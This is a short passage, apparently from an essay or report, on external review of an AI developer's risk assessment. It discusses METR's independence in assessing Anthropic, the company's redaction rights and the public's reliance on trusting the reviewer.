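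Using outside reviewers is better than applying a fixed discount, because they can examine what insiders know without being paid by the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models. Anthropic could redact what METR wrote, but METR could say where material had been removed and whether it mattered. The public still has to trust METR about evidence it can't see, and so far the arrangement has produced this kind of estimate for only one company.
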